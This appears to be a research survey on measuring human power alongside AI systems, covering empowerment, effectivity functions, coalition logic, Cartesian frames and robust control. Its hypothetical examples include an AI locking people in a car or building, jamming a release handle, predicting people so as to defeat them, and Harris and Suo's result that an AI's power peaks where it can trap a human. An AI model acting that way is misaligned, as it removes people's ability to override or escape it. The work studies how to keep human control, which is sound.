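# Human power that depends on an AI system's cooperation, and human control that does not

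## Options that exist only while an AI cooperates

AI safety research often uses "power" to mean what people can bring about if they choose to. AI systems can greatly increase that power. They can also reduce it, and several researchers have argued that people may gradually lose power as they hand more decisions to machines. These gains and losses are hard to measure because a count of what people can do today doesn't separate the things they can do only while an AI keeps helping from the things they could still do if it refused or were unavailable.

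Suppose a person is sitting in a parked car that an AI drives. The car can take them to any of eight places, including where they are now. If someone switches the AI off, the person can open the door by hand and has two of the eight options left, staying put or walking next door. While the AI is on, it can lock the door.

A person's choice about where they will be in an hour is usually measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon measured a choice among equally likely possibilities by the logarithm of their number. One of his reasons was that the logarithm grows the way people expect such a quantity to grow. Adding one relay to a bank doubles the number of states the bank can be in, but it feels like adding one unit of storage, and the base-2 logarithm rises by exactly one. Shannon called the unit a binary digit, or bit,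 a word he credited to J. W. Tukey. A choice between two places is 1 bit, a choice among eight is 3 bits, and a single possibility is 0 bits, or no choice.

The passenger therefore has 3 bits if the AI cooperates, 1 bit if someone removes the AI, and 0 bits if the AI locks the door. The count is 0 whether the AI then stays parked or drives somewhere it chooses, because the passenger can only be where the car is.

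Now suppose the manufacturer fits a mechanical release handle that opens the door and stops the motor whatever the AI does. It has to do both because an open door is little use in a moving car. Only one of the figures changes.

| What the AI does | Without the release | With the release |
|---|---|---|
| Drives wherever the passenger asks | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Nothing, because someone has switched it off | 1 bit | 1 bit |
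| Tries to lock the passenger in | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The handle matters more than anything else in the car to a passenger who fears being trapped, but it does not affect the cooperative figure. That figure assumes the AI cooperates, and a cooperating AI never locks the door, so the calculation leaves out the situation in which the handle would make a difference. The figure can also rise when control has not improved. If the manufacturer adds eight destinations, the figure goes from 3 bits to 4, but a passenger in a locked car without the handle still has no control.

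The three rows show three different quantities. *Conditional power* is what people can bring about if the AI follows one given policy, usually a cooperative one. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. The passenger has 3 bits of conditional power if the AI's policy is to drive wherever they ask. *Power after removal* is what people can bring about when the AI is off or absent, which here is 1 bit with or without the handle. *Robust control* is what people can bring about no matter which of a stated set of things the AI does. If the set contains driving as asked and trying to lock the door, the handle raises robust control from 0 bits to 1.

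That last definition depends heavily on the stated set. If the AI could also jam the handle, the figure would return to 0. Calling the release mechanical implies that the AI cannot jam it, which an engineer can check by taking the door apart. Nobody can guarantee anything against an AI that might do anything at all, so every figure for robust control depends on a stated or unstated list of what the AI can do.

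### Removal and noncooperation

*Noncooperation* is any AI behaviour that withholds help or works against what people are trying to do, from refusal to active opposition. At the mild end, it resembles the AI being absent. If a car's AI declines to drive but leaves the door alone, the passenger has the same 1 bit of choice, to stay or get out, as they would if the AI were off. An AI that locks the door leaves the passenger with less choice than if it were off.

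*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes two pathways from a human's action to what a robot later senses. The human can change the world directly, or the robot can perceive the action and react, so that the effect passes through the robot's behaviour. Likewise, the passenger can walk next door directly but needs the AI to act on a request to get somewhere distant. Removing the AI cuts the pathway that runs through it and leaves the direct one open. An AI that is present and opposed can cut both, because it can act on things the direct pathway depends on, such as a door.

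Removing an AI can also restrict people more than its refusal to cooperate would. If the car's door opens only on a signal from the AI's computer, an AI that refuses to drive might still let the passenger out, but switching it off would shut them in. Salge and Polani similarly call the "kill switch" crude as a general safety measure, because a robot may be carrying out a vital function when someone stops it, and stopping it then causes harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, extends the point to whole organisations. If finance, communications, logistics or medicine come to run on an AI system, the people in charge may keep both the legal authority to stop it and physical access to the machines, but still find it hard to act because they have no workable alternative.

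The remedies differ as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. These all raise power after removal, but none of them stops an AI from locking a door. The handle does, though it adds nothing to what the passenger can do on foot. Pulling it turns an uncooperative AI into an absent one, so power after removal limits what the handle secures. In a desert with nothing within walking distance, a passenger who pulled it could get out but still couldn't reach anywhere.

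In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an AI to maintain human power. They suggest one correction for a robot that may become "defunct" and do nothing, and another for a robot that may become "corrupted" and work to reduce the power it was built to protect.

### States, actions and goals

Researchers need a model of the world to calculate such figures for anything more complicated than a parked car. In these models, a *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the car is, whether the door is locked, and whether the AI is running. An *action* is something an agent can do in a given state. For every state and every combination of actions by the people and the AI, the model gives the probability of each possible next state.

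Heitzig and Potham define a *goal* as the set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. "Be at the station" is the set of all states in which the person is at the station, whatever the weather and whoever else is there. This definition lets them assess a person's power without knowing what the person wants, by taking a wide range of goals that someone might have and asking how well the person could attain each one. On their measure, someone who can pick any one of k goals and be certain of attaining it has log2 k bits of power. If the goals are the eight places, the person with the cooperative car has 3 bits. They compute this power under the policy that the robot itself follows.

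A person's prospects depend on the AI's policy as well as their own. When a passenger asks an AI driver to go to the station, the passenger's action and the current state are the same whether the AI's policy is to drive there or to lock the door, but the next state is different.

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Counting outcomes works when every action has one certain result. When actions can misfire, the count needs a correction for chance, which Shannon had already worked out for telegraph and telephone lines. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* considers a line that carries 1,000 symbols a second, each a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, where noise flips one symbol in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, fewer than the 990 symbols that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty subtracts 81 bits from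 the 1,000 sent. If the noise is so bad that the symbols received have no connection with those sent, the line transmits no information. Counting matches would wrongly give 500 bits a second, because half the symbols still match by luck, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin to guess each one.

The quantity in this calculation is *mutual information*: how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another. If A is what the sender sends, S is what the receiver gets, and H stands for uncertainty in bits, then

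I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where the last term is the uncertainty about A that remains once S is known. The result depends partly on the sender's habits. Someone who only ever sends 0 conveys nothing, even over a perfect line. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of sending could achieve, which makes it a property of the line alone.

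Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), applied this idea to agents. They treated an agent's actions as the signal it sends and its later sensor reading as the signal it receives, with the world as the line between them. *Empowerment* is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses after the last action, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including random ones. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the part of the world's later state that the agent can perceive.

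In their simplest example, which is deterministic, an agent on an endless square grid senses its own position and can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. After one step it can be in any of five cells, so its empowerment is log2 5, about 2.3 bits. Two steps allow 25 different sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell, so the agent can reach only 13 cells. Empowerment counts distinguishable results rather than the ways of producing them, so it is log2 13, about 3.7 bits.

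Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. Over five steps, the agent has about 5.9 bits of empowerment on open ground. A fixed box nearby lowers this slightly because it blocks some routes. A box that the agent can see and push raises it to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can now affect the box's final position as well as its own. Objects around an agent can therefore raise or lower its empowerment, depending on how they respond to it. The AI in the car can do either, and can change from one to the other.

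A car with two buttons, one for home and one for work, is a noisy version of Shannon's line if it goes to the wrong place on one trip in a hundred. By the same arithmetic, the passenger has 0.919 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If the car ignores the buttons and picks its destination at random, the passenger has 0 bits, although they arrive where they asked to go half the time. A car that *always* goes to the other place never obeys, but it gives the passenger the full bit because they can learn to press the wrong button. Salge and Polani note that a robot extends a person's empowerment by responding consistently, even if its responses only loosely match what the person did.

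In Klyubin and colleagues' account, an agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control over the world, and its empowerment is zero. The passenger behind the locked door is in this position if we count only places on the map as different results, because whatever they press or say, they will be in the same place in an hour. If we also counted seats, they could move to the back seat and would have more than 0 bits of empowerment. Somebody has to decide which differences count. In a second paper from the same year, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which is one result if only the visible page matters and two if the reader's sensations matter as well.

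Empowerment also depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the calculation treats the agent as free to act and ignores any strategy it normally follows. A passenger who can travel to eight places has 3 bits of empowerment, whether they have visited all eight or go to the same office every day.

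Under the definition, only one agent has this freedom, and everything else is part of the channel between action and result. When Salge and Polani calculate the empowerment of a human who shares a room with a robot, they treat the robot as part of the human's surroundings. The AI's policy then affects the passenger's empowerment as noise affects a telephone line. The 3, 1 and 0 bits of the original car are the capacities of three different channels, and calculating a person's empowerment requires first deciding which AI, if any, to include in the channel.

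Salge and Polani report an experiment, with the roles reversed, in which a machine's behavior depended on what it assumed a human would do. A computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game chose its moves partly to preserve its own empowerment, and the player could kill it with an arrow. The companion avoided standing in the direction of the player as long as its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, who ran the experiment, then added a "trust" assumption that the player would never do something that destroyed all the companion's empowerment. This made the companion less inclined to flee, although the player could still shoot it.

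Anyone who measures human power similarly has to decide whether to assume that the AI will keep behaving as it does now, that it may refuse or resist, or that it is gone. Where these assumptions give different figures, as they do for the passenger, the person measuring also has to decide which figure to use to judge whether people are still in charge.

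## What people can bring about whatever the AI does

The most basic question about someone's power is whether they can bring about a particular outcome, and it has a yes-or-no answer. When an AI's choices also affect the outcome, being able to bring it about "whatever the AI does" can mean two things.

Suppose an AI runs the locks on a building's two exits, north and south, and the wiring allows it to lock only one at a time. A person inside can try the north exit, try the south exit or stay put, and the AI chooses at the same moment. Anyone who tries a locked exit stays inside. In this table, the rows are the person's actions, the columns are the AI's, and each cell gives the outcome.

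| | AI locks neither | AI locks north | AI locks south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person tries north | outside | inside | outside |
| Person tries south | outside | outside | inside |
| Person stays put | inside | inside | inside |

Let X be a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the person is outside, and let o(h, a) be the outcome when the person does h and the AI does a. Suppose the AI's actual policy is a\*, which is to lock neither exit. Saying that the person "can" reach X might mean any of four things. In the formulas, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "is in".

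| Claim | Formula | What the table must contain | True of "outside"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human and the AI together can reach X | ∃h ∃a: o(h, a) ∈ X | An X anywhere | Yes |
| The human can reach X given the AI's actual policy | ∃h: o(h, a\*) ∈ X | An X in the AI's actual column | Yes |
| The human has an answer to every AI action (*beta-effectivity*) | ∀a ∃h: o(h, a) ∈ X | An X in every column | Yes |
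| One human action works against every AI action (*alpha-effectivity*) | ∃h ∀a: o(h, a) ∈ X | A row made up entirely of X | No |

Each claim implies the one above it. If a row contains only X, then every column contains an X, so the AI's actual column contains one, and so the table does too. None of these implications holds in reverse. If new wiring let the AI lock both exits, the table would gain a column with "inside" in every row. The person would no longer have a way to leave under every AI action, but they could still leave as long as the AI's policy was to lock neither exit. If its policy were to lock both, they could leave only if the AI changed what it did.

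The claim about the AI's actual policy describes conditional power. Robust control could mean either alpha- or beta-effectivity, and in this building the person has only beta-effectivity. Whichever exit the AI locks, the other is open, so the person always has a way out. But no single action is sure to work, because the AI may lock the exit they try. If they knew which exit the AI was going to lock, they could always leave by the other.

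### From committees to coalition logic

These definitions come from the study of voting. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, described the power of groups in a committee with an *effectivity function*, which records, for each group and each set of outcomes, whether the group can force the result into that set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) applies the idea to the Treaty of Rome, which gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes, so the three largest countries could pass one whatever the others did. Luxembourg's vote never affected the result on these proposals, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and could never total exactly 11. Proposals from elsewhere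 also needed the support of four countries, so the three largest could not pass those alone.

*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) formally defines alpha-effectivity for groups. A group is alpha-effective for a set of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that puts the outcome in that set whatever strategy the people outside the group use. If the group is the person and everyone else is the AI, this is the bottom row of the table of claims.

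*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) builds a logic on this definition, called *coalition logic*. The formula [C]φ means that the coalition C can guarantee that the statement φ will be true in the next state. Pauly's models assign a result to every combination of actions, because a separate list of what each agent can do does not determine what happens when they all act at once.

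In this logic, if a coalition can force X, the agents outside it cannot force the opposite of X, because otherwise both could use their power and produce a contradiction. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) shows that when agents move simultaneously, there can be cases where a coalition cannot force X and the others cannot force its opposite either. In the building, for example, the person cannot guarantee getting outside, and the AI cannot guarantee keeping them in.

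This failure is another form of the gap between alpha- and beta-effectivity. A person has no answer to an AI action exactly when that action prevents X whatever the person does. A person is therefore beta-effective for X exactly when the AI cannot force the opposite of X. The AI then has no sure way to stop the person, which is weaker than the person having a sure way to succeed.

In *Beyond Ability*, Wang (2026) uses the term *full inability* for an agent that can force neither a statement nor its opposite, and suggests it as a requirement for containing AI systems. This requirement limits the AI without putting anyone else in charge. The AI in the building is already fully unable to settle whether the person gets outside, but the person still has no guarantee of getting out. It is more useful to require that people can force both a statement and its opposite, which implies that the AI can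 force neither.

Coalition logic describes what a group can bring about in one step. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed independently at around the same time, covers sequences of steps. Its formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the group C has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever all the other agents do. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) calls this a "somewhat extreme perspective", because real agents usually mix cooperation with competition. That is a fair objection to using ATL to predict what will happen, but it has less force when the question is what people could still do if an AI stopped cooperating.

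### Ensurable, preventable and controllable sets

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, states the strong sense of ability in a form that applies directly to a table like the one for the building. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a rule giving the outcome of each pair. If the human is the agent and the AI is the environment, the definitions are:

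Ensure = {X : ∃h ∀a, o(h, a) ∈ X}

Prevent = {X : ∃h ∀a, o(h, a) ∉ X}

Control = Ensure ∩ Prevent

A set of outcomes is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside it, which is the same as alpha-effectivity. It is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside it, and *controllable* if it is both, so that the person can decide whether the outcome falls in the set. In the building example, the person can prevent "outside" by staying put but cannot ensure it, so they do not control whether they get out. A fire door that the AI could not lock would give them that control by adding a row with "outside" in every column.

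Adding a single column to the table can remove all of a person's control. Garrabrant describes a person who chooses whether to carry an umbrella, then adds a possible environment in which a meteor strikes before this person is born. The person now controls nothing, because none of their choices affects what happens in the meteor column. They can ensure only weaker statements, such as "I carry an umbrella or the meteor strikes". An AI action that would defeat every human action has the same effect on any table that includes it, however unlikely the action is.

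The remedy is to say which columns count. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines an operation called *Assume*, which deletes every environment outside a chosen set. Deleting columns can add to what a person can ensure but never reduce it, because each row then has fewer cells that could contain an outcome the person wants to rule out. The result ranges from control against everything in the table, when every column remains, to conditional power, when only the AI's actual policy remains.

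A second operation, *Commit*, deletes some of an agent's own options. If the AI commits never to lock the north exit, the "AI locks north" column disappears. The same column disappears if an analyst merely assumes that the AI will never lock that exit. The resulting tables are identical, and in both the person can ensure getting outside by trying north. But the AI loses the ability to lock the exit only if it makes the commitment. Anyone who infers a guarantee from such a table therefore needs to know which operation removed the missing columns.

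### Who moves first and who sees what

So far the person and the AI have chosen without seeing each other's choice. If a light above each exit shows whether it is locked, the person can follow a rule such as "try whichever exit is open". There are 27 such rules, because the AI has three possible actions and the person has three possible responses to each. Each rule is a row in a larger table. The row for "try whichever exit is open" contains "outside" in every column, so the person is now alpha-effective for getting out.

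Garrabrant's umbrella example shows the same growth. A person who cannot see the weather controls only whether they carry an umbrella. If they look outside first, they also control whether the umbrella matches the weather, because they can now choose to carry it exactly when it rains.

The AI gains in the same way from seeing the person. If a camera shows it which exit they are walking towards, it can follow the rule "lock the exit the person tries". That rule adds a column to the table with "inside" in every cell.

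| Who sees the other's choice | Can the person guarantee getting out? | Can the AI guarantee keeping them in? |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the locks | Yes | No |
| Neither sees | No | No |
| The AI sees the person | No | Yes |

The camera case also shows why the columns should be policies and not single actions. In the original table, the person has an answer to each action the AI can take, but those answers may not work against an AI that waits to see what the person does. If the AI's policy is to lock whichever exit they try, they are stuck, even though every column of the original table contains a way out.

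The gap between alpha- and beta-effectivity closes once either side can see the other's choice before making its own. If the person sees the AI's choice and has a successful response to each AI action, those responses form one rule that always works. If the AI sees the person's choice and no single human action guarantees the person's goal, the AI's replies form one rule that always defeats the person. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It adds an order of moves to ATL, with each agent seeing the moves before its own, and shows that exactly one side can then force its goal. It also shows that an agent never loses ability by moving later.

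In a simpler example from Peleg, two people each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, neither can guarantee that the shirts match. But if one dresses first, the other can choose whether they match, even though both people have the same shirts and rights as before.

Newman and colleagues note that moving after another agent is interchangeable with knowing that agent's strategy in advance. An AI that could predict people reliably would therefore have the advantage of moving second without having to wait, and people would lose every ability that depended on the AI not knowing what they would do. They would keep the abilities that alpha-effectivity counts, since an action that works against everything the AI could do still works when the AI knows it is coming. This is a strong reason to use alpha-effectivity for robust control. If people can observe what an AI is doing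 and react in time, their table should include rows for those reactions. If they can't, beta-effectivity counts an ability they don't have.

People may also not know what situation they are in. Some combination opens a safe, but a person who doesn't know it can't be sure of opening the safe. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) notes that one earlier version of ATL let agents act differently in situations they could not tell apart, which in effect assumed that they always knew the current state. Under that version, the person could open the safe. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reads the ATL formula more strictly, to mean that agents can "identify and execute" a strategy that works. The stricter reading suits questions about AI better, because a way to stop a system is of little use to people who can't tell it from ways that would fail.

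### Longer horizons

Ability also depends on how far ahead one looks. ATL has separate operators for the next state, "now or at some time in the future", and "always from now on". A person may be able to bring about a result in one of these senses but not the others.

In the building without lights or a camera, suppose the person can try an exit every minute, and the locks overheat, so the AI cannot lock the same exit twice in a row. The person still can't guarantee being outside after one minute, but they can guarantee it after two by trying the north exit and, if it was locked, trying it again.

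In the 2001 paper, Pauly gives a general method for finding such guarantees by working backwards from the goal. It starts with the final states in which the goal holds, adds every state from which the coalition can guarantee reaching that set in one step, and repeats until there is nothing more to add. Here it starts with "outside". It then adds the two states in which the AI has just locked one of the exits, since the person can leave by the other. The starting state is added last, because trying the north exit leads either outside or to a state already in the set.

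More time makes it easier to reach a goal once and harder to keep a condition true throughout. If the AI could fit a second lock circuit overnight, a person who could see the locks would be sure of getting out today, but anyone who stayed until tomorrow would have no guarantee of getting out. A claim that people can stop an AI system therefore needs to include a date as well as a list of what the AI can do. People may be able to stop it now but lose that ability through steps the AI can already take.

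### What yes-or-no ability leaves out

Without the overheating, the person in the building is never guaranteed to get out, however many minutes they have, because the AI might lock whichever exit they try each time. But if they choose an exit by tossing a coin, and the AI cannot see or predict the toss, each attempt succeeds at least half the time, so the chance that they are still inside after ten attempts is at most 1 in 1,024. The yes-or-no answers are the same for a building with ten exits and one lock, but choosing among the ten at random gets the person out on the first attempt at least nine times in ten.

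The basic theory of Cartesian frames has no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) proposes a looser notion called *manageability*, which is what an agent can ensure with a given level of certainty if other agents behave in particular ways. Such a probability is only as reliable as the assumption about how those agents behave. By contrast, the coin-tosser's probability of one-half holds whichever lock the AI chooses, as long as the AI cannot foresee the toss.

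A list of guarantees also leaves out what an action allows others to do. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two robots that operate a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to the junior one. In a second version, delegation is broken and always closes the gate. Every robot and every group has the same guarantees in both versions, since the senior robot can force the gate open or closed in each. Chen and colleagues distinguish the versions by recording the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves possible. Only working delegation leaves both open and closed possible. If the senior robot were a person and the junior one an AI, a list of guarantees would not show whether the person could delegate the decision to the AI.

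The number of outcomes that someone can choose among is missing too. A person who can ensure that they are outside may have one street to walk out into or eight. Finding out requires checking each street separately and counting the mutually exclusive results the person can ensure. If there are k of them, the person has at least log2 k bits of choice whatever the AI does. Counting controllable sets without checking that they exclude one another gives a misleading figure. In Garrabrant's example, seeing the weather raises the number of controllable sets from two to four, but at most two of the four can be mutually exclusive. The person can now make the umbrella match the rain, but still has only 1 bit of choice by this count.

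## Measuring human power with the AI's behaviour held fixed

A list of what people can guarantee doesn't account for how likely an AI is to take each possible action. Most published measures of human power instead fix the AI's behaviour and calculate what people can achieve alongside it, so they measure conditional power. Some assumption about the AI's behaviour is unavoidable, because its policy helps determine the outcome of each human action.

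Suppose a model of the world gives P(s′ | s, h, a), the probability of reaching state s′ from state s when the person does h and the AI does a. The person chooses only h. To find out where h leads, the calculation averages over the AI's possible actions, weighting each by how often the AI's policy π selects it:

P(s′ | s, h; π) = Σₐ π(a | s, h) P(s′ | s, h, a).

This is the channel from the person's action to the later state, and π is part of it. The AI's choice can depend on h if the AI sees what the person does, as a car's AI does when a passenger names a destination. The person's empowerment under that policy is the capacity of the channel:

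E(s; π) = max I(h; s′ | s, π),

where the maximum is over the ways the person could choose h, which is a sequence of actions over longer horizons.

In the building example, the AI can lock the north exit, the south exit or neither, and the person inside can try one exit or stay put. If we distinguish only between ending up inside and ending up outside, the person can have at most 1 bit of power.

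| The AI's policy | The person's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Lock neither exit | 1 bit |
| Always lock the north exit | 1 bit |
| Toss a coin and lock north or south | 0.32 bits |
| Pick at random among locking neither, north and south | 0.47 bits |
| Watch the person and lock whichever exit they try | 0 bits |

When the AI tosses a coin, anyone who tries an exit gets out half the time. The person's best pattern is to try an exit two times in five and otherwise stay put. The result then has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, of which the coin toss accounts for 0.40, leaving 0.32. The exits and the person are the same in every row.

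The second row also assumes that the person knows the north exit is the locked one, because the maximum uses the best way of acting under π. Someone who didn't know this might try north and stay inside.

### Taking the AI's policy as given

Salge and Polani treat the robot as part of the human's surroundings. They simulated a laser beam that blocks a person's way but does not harm a robot, and calculated the person's empowerment for each place the robot could be. Empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, which let the person walk past, and low when the robot stood next to the person and got in the way.

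In another simulation they reversed the roles and mapped a robot's empowerment around a person whose approach would trigger its safety shutdown. Changing only the prediction of how the person would move changed the robot's empowerment. Their calculations also fix each sequence of actions at the start, so the agent whose power they measure cannot respond partway through to what the other does. They say that for this reason they have not yet treated true multi-agent empowerment.

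In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) also hold the human's behaviour fixed. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time, when both the person and the AI follow their current policies. They sum this over time, giving later moments less weight. They take no maximum, because they can only sample what the two agents actually do. The passenger who goes to the same office every day therefore has 0 bits of effective empowerment, despite having 3 bits of empowerment.

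The same paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward has a lower bound that rises with the square root of effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover the states evenly, that every state is reachable, and that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Reward and empowerment are both calculated for the same AI policy, so the bound no longer applies if the AI starts behaving differently.

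Writing the policy as an argument makes it possible to compare policies. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the space. They define the assistant's harm to the bystander as

D = J(π_ref) − J(π),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment totalled over an episode, π is the policy the assistant learned and π_ref is a reference policy. In their experiments the reference is an assistant that acts at random. That is not the same as having no assistant, because a random one can push a box into the bystander's way or clear a path by luck. D therefore does not measure the gap between conditional power and power after removal.

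### Treating the other agent as random, noisy or still

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute while someone is playing a game. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used a faster proxy, which simulates random actions from the current state and measures the variance of the final states. They used it to train an AI copilot for a game in which a player lands a spacecraft. The player and the copilot control the same thrusters, so the variance measures how widely the lander can move, regardless of which of them is moving it.

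Variance also measures spread rather than control. If a car picks its destination at random, its final position varies widely, but its passenger has no control over it. Two destinations a hundred kilometres apart have a larger variance than eight in the same town, but they offer less choice. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in works only if random disturbances are weak and have the same strength everywhere.

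Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, made a similar assumption about the player of a dungeon game. Their computer-controlled opponent scores its moves by *coupled empowerment*, a weighted sum of its own empowerment (default weight 0.5), the player's empowerment (−0.5) and its influence on what the player perceives (0.1). When the opponent looks beyond the player's next turn, it treats all the player's actions as equally likely, so stepping into lava is as likely as stepping around it. The opponent's behaviour adapted when the designers changed the levels and the characters' abilities, with no change to the scoring rule. The researchers had earlier built a companion from the same formula by giving the player's empowerment a positive weight.

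Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Both could move any box in the room and freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistant that inferred goals left the bystander with less empowerment than the random reference in 96 of 100 layouts, compared with 27 for the one that maximized empowerment. They suggest that this is because the empowerment calculation assumes the bystander moves randomly, so the assistant using it has already allowed for the bystander's movements and has less to gain from stopping them.

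Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat everyone else's actions as interference on an agent's line to its own future. In the simplest case, with one quantity to control, the capacity is

½ log2(1 + signal / noise).

If an agent's actions have a signal power of 15 and the background noise has a power of 1, the agent has a capacity of 2 bits. If a second agent adds interference with a power of 4, the noise rises to 5 and the first agent's capacity falls to 1 bit. The method finds an equilibrium in which each agent spreads its possible actions to maximize its own capacity, given how the others spread theirs. When an agent then chooses an actual move, the method instead assumes that all the other agents' actions are zero.

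With these rules, two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated when they were about equally strong; otherwise, one dominated. A flock of 125 agents, each maximizing its own empowerment, split into two bands heading in opposite directions. An agent in this method can help another by moving to a better position, but the calculation cannot represent an agent that waits for a request and carries it out, and would treat that agent's actions as noise.

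### Giving the AI goals of its own

Another family of measures comes from the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues, who defined *POWER* for a single agent. It is the average long-run reward the agent could collect across many reward functions, each representing a possible goal. This is a form of goal-attainment capability, with rewards in place of a single target. In a shared world, the reward also depends on what others do. Stavrianos extended the idea to several agents to try to formalize the intuition that advanced agents will fight over resources.

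Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER for a simulated human and AI on a grid. The human first learns the best policy for each possible goal with no AI present. The experimenters then freeze those policies, and the AI learns the best policy for its own goals against them. The order is meant to represent an AI that learns far faster than people do. The human's POWER in state s is

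POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s; π_H, π_A) − R(s)],

where π_H and π_A are the two policies, V is the total reward the human collects from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over pairs of goals. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The human never adapts to the AI. If the AI stands in a corridor on the human's old route, the human does not learn to go around it. The figure therefore measures how well the human's old habits work once the AI is acting. The human might achieve more by changing them.

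Harris and Suo gave the two agents statistically independent goals in a maze with 31 cells. Across all their joint positions, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was −0.54 when both were short-sighted and −0.32 when both were far-sighted. They then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. For the far-sighted pair, the negative correlation strengthened to −0.45, and the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. For the short-sighted pair, it weakened slightly, also to −0.45, because both agents did better by keeping apart. The AI had no goal of harming the human in any of these runs.

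| Measure | Assumption about the other agent | Assumption about the agent whose power it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Salge and Polani | Behaves as the model of the surroundings specifies | Can choose any sequence of actions, but fixes it in advance |
| Myers and colleagues | Follows its current policy | Follows its current policy |
| Yang and colleagues | Assistant follows its learned policy, or acts at random for the reference figure | Follows a fixed policy |
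| Du and colleagues, lander game | Shares the controls, with no separate model | Acts at random in simulated runs |
| Guckelsberger and colleagues | Player chooses every action with equal probability | Can choose any sequence of actions |
| Shah and colleagues | Adds interference, then does nothing when an agent picks its move | Spreads its actions to maximize its own capacity |
| Harris and Suo, human's POWER | AI does the best it can for its own goals | Keeps the policy it learned before the AI arrived |

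### What conditional figures are good for

Someone deciding whether to buy a self-driving car mostly wants to know where it will take them. If the car's AI has a long record of driving as asked, a measure of the buyer's power that assumes the AI will keep doing so predicts this better than one that assumes it might lock the doors.

Conditional figures are also useful for comparing assistants, because π can change while the surroundings stay the same. Yang and colleagues ran both of their assistants on the same random layouts. When the assistants could push only adjacent boxes, the one that maximized the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 43% of layouts and the one that inferred goals did so in 49%, a difference that was not significant. When they could move any box, the figures were 31% and 58%. The choice of objective mattered more when the assistants were more capable, which could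 not have been learned from the layouts alone.

The most common use is training an AI to help people whose goals it does not know. Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant tried to infer the person's goal from their movements, treating every cell as a candidate. It succeeded in 50% of trials. In the others, it sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment succeeded every time. When there were only two candidate goals, one of them correct, the inferring assistant also succeeded every time and took 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment-maximizing assistant.

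The lander experiment tested the approach with 20 human players. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose training also rewarded the variance stand-in. This is good evidence that an AI can help people succeed without knowing their goals, at least in a small game where helping mostly means keeping the craft steady.

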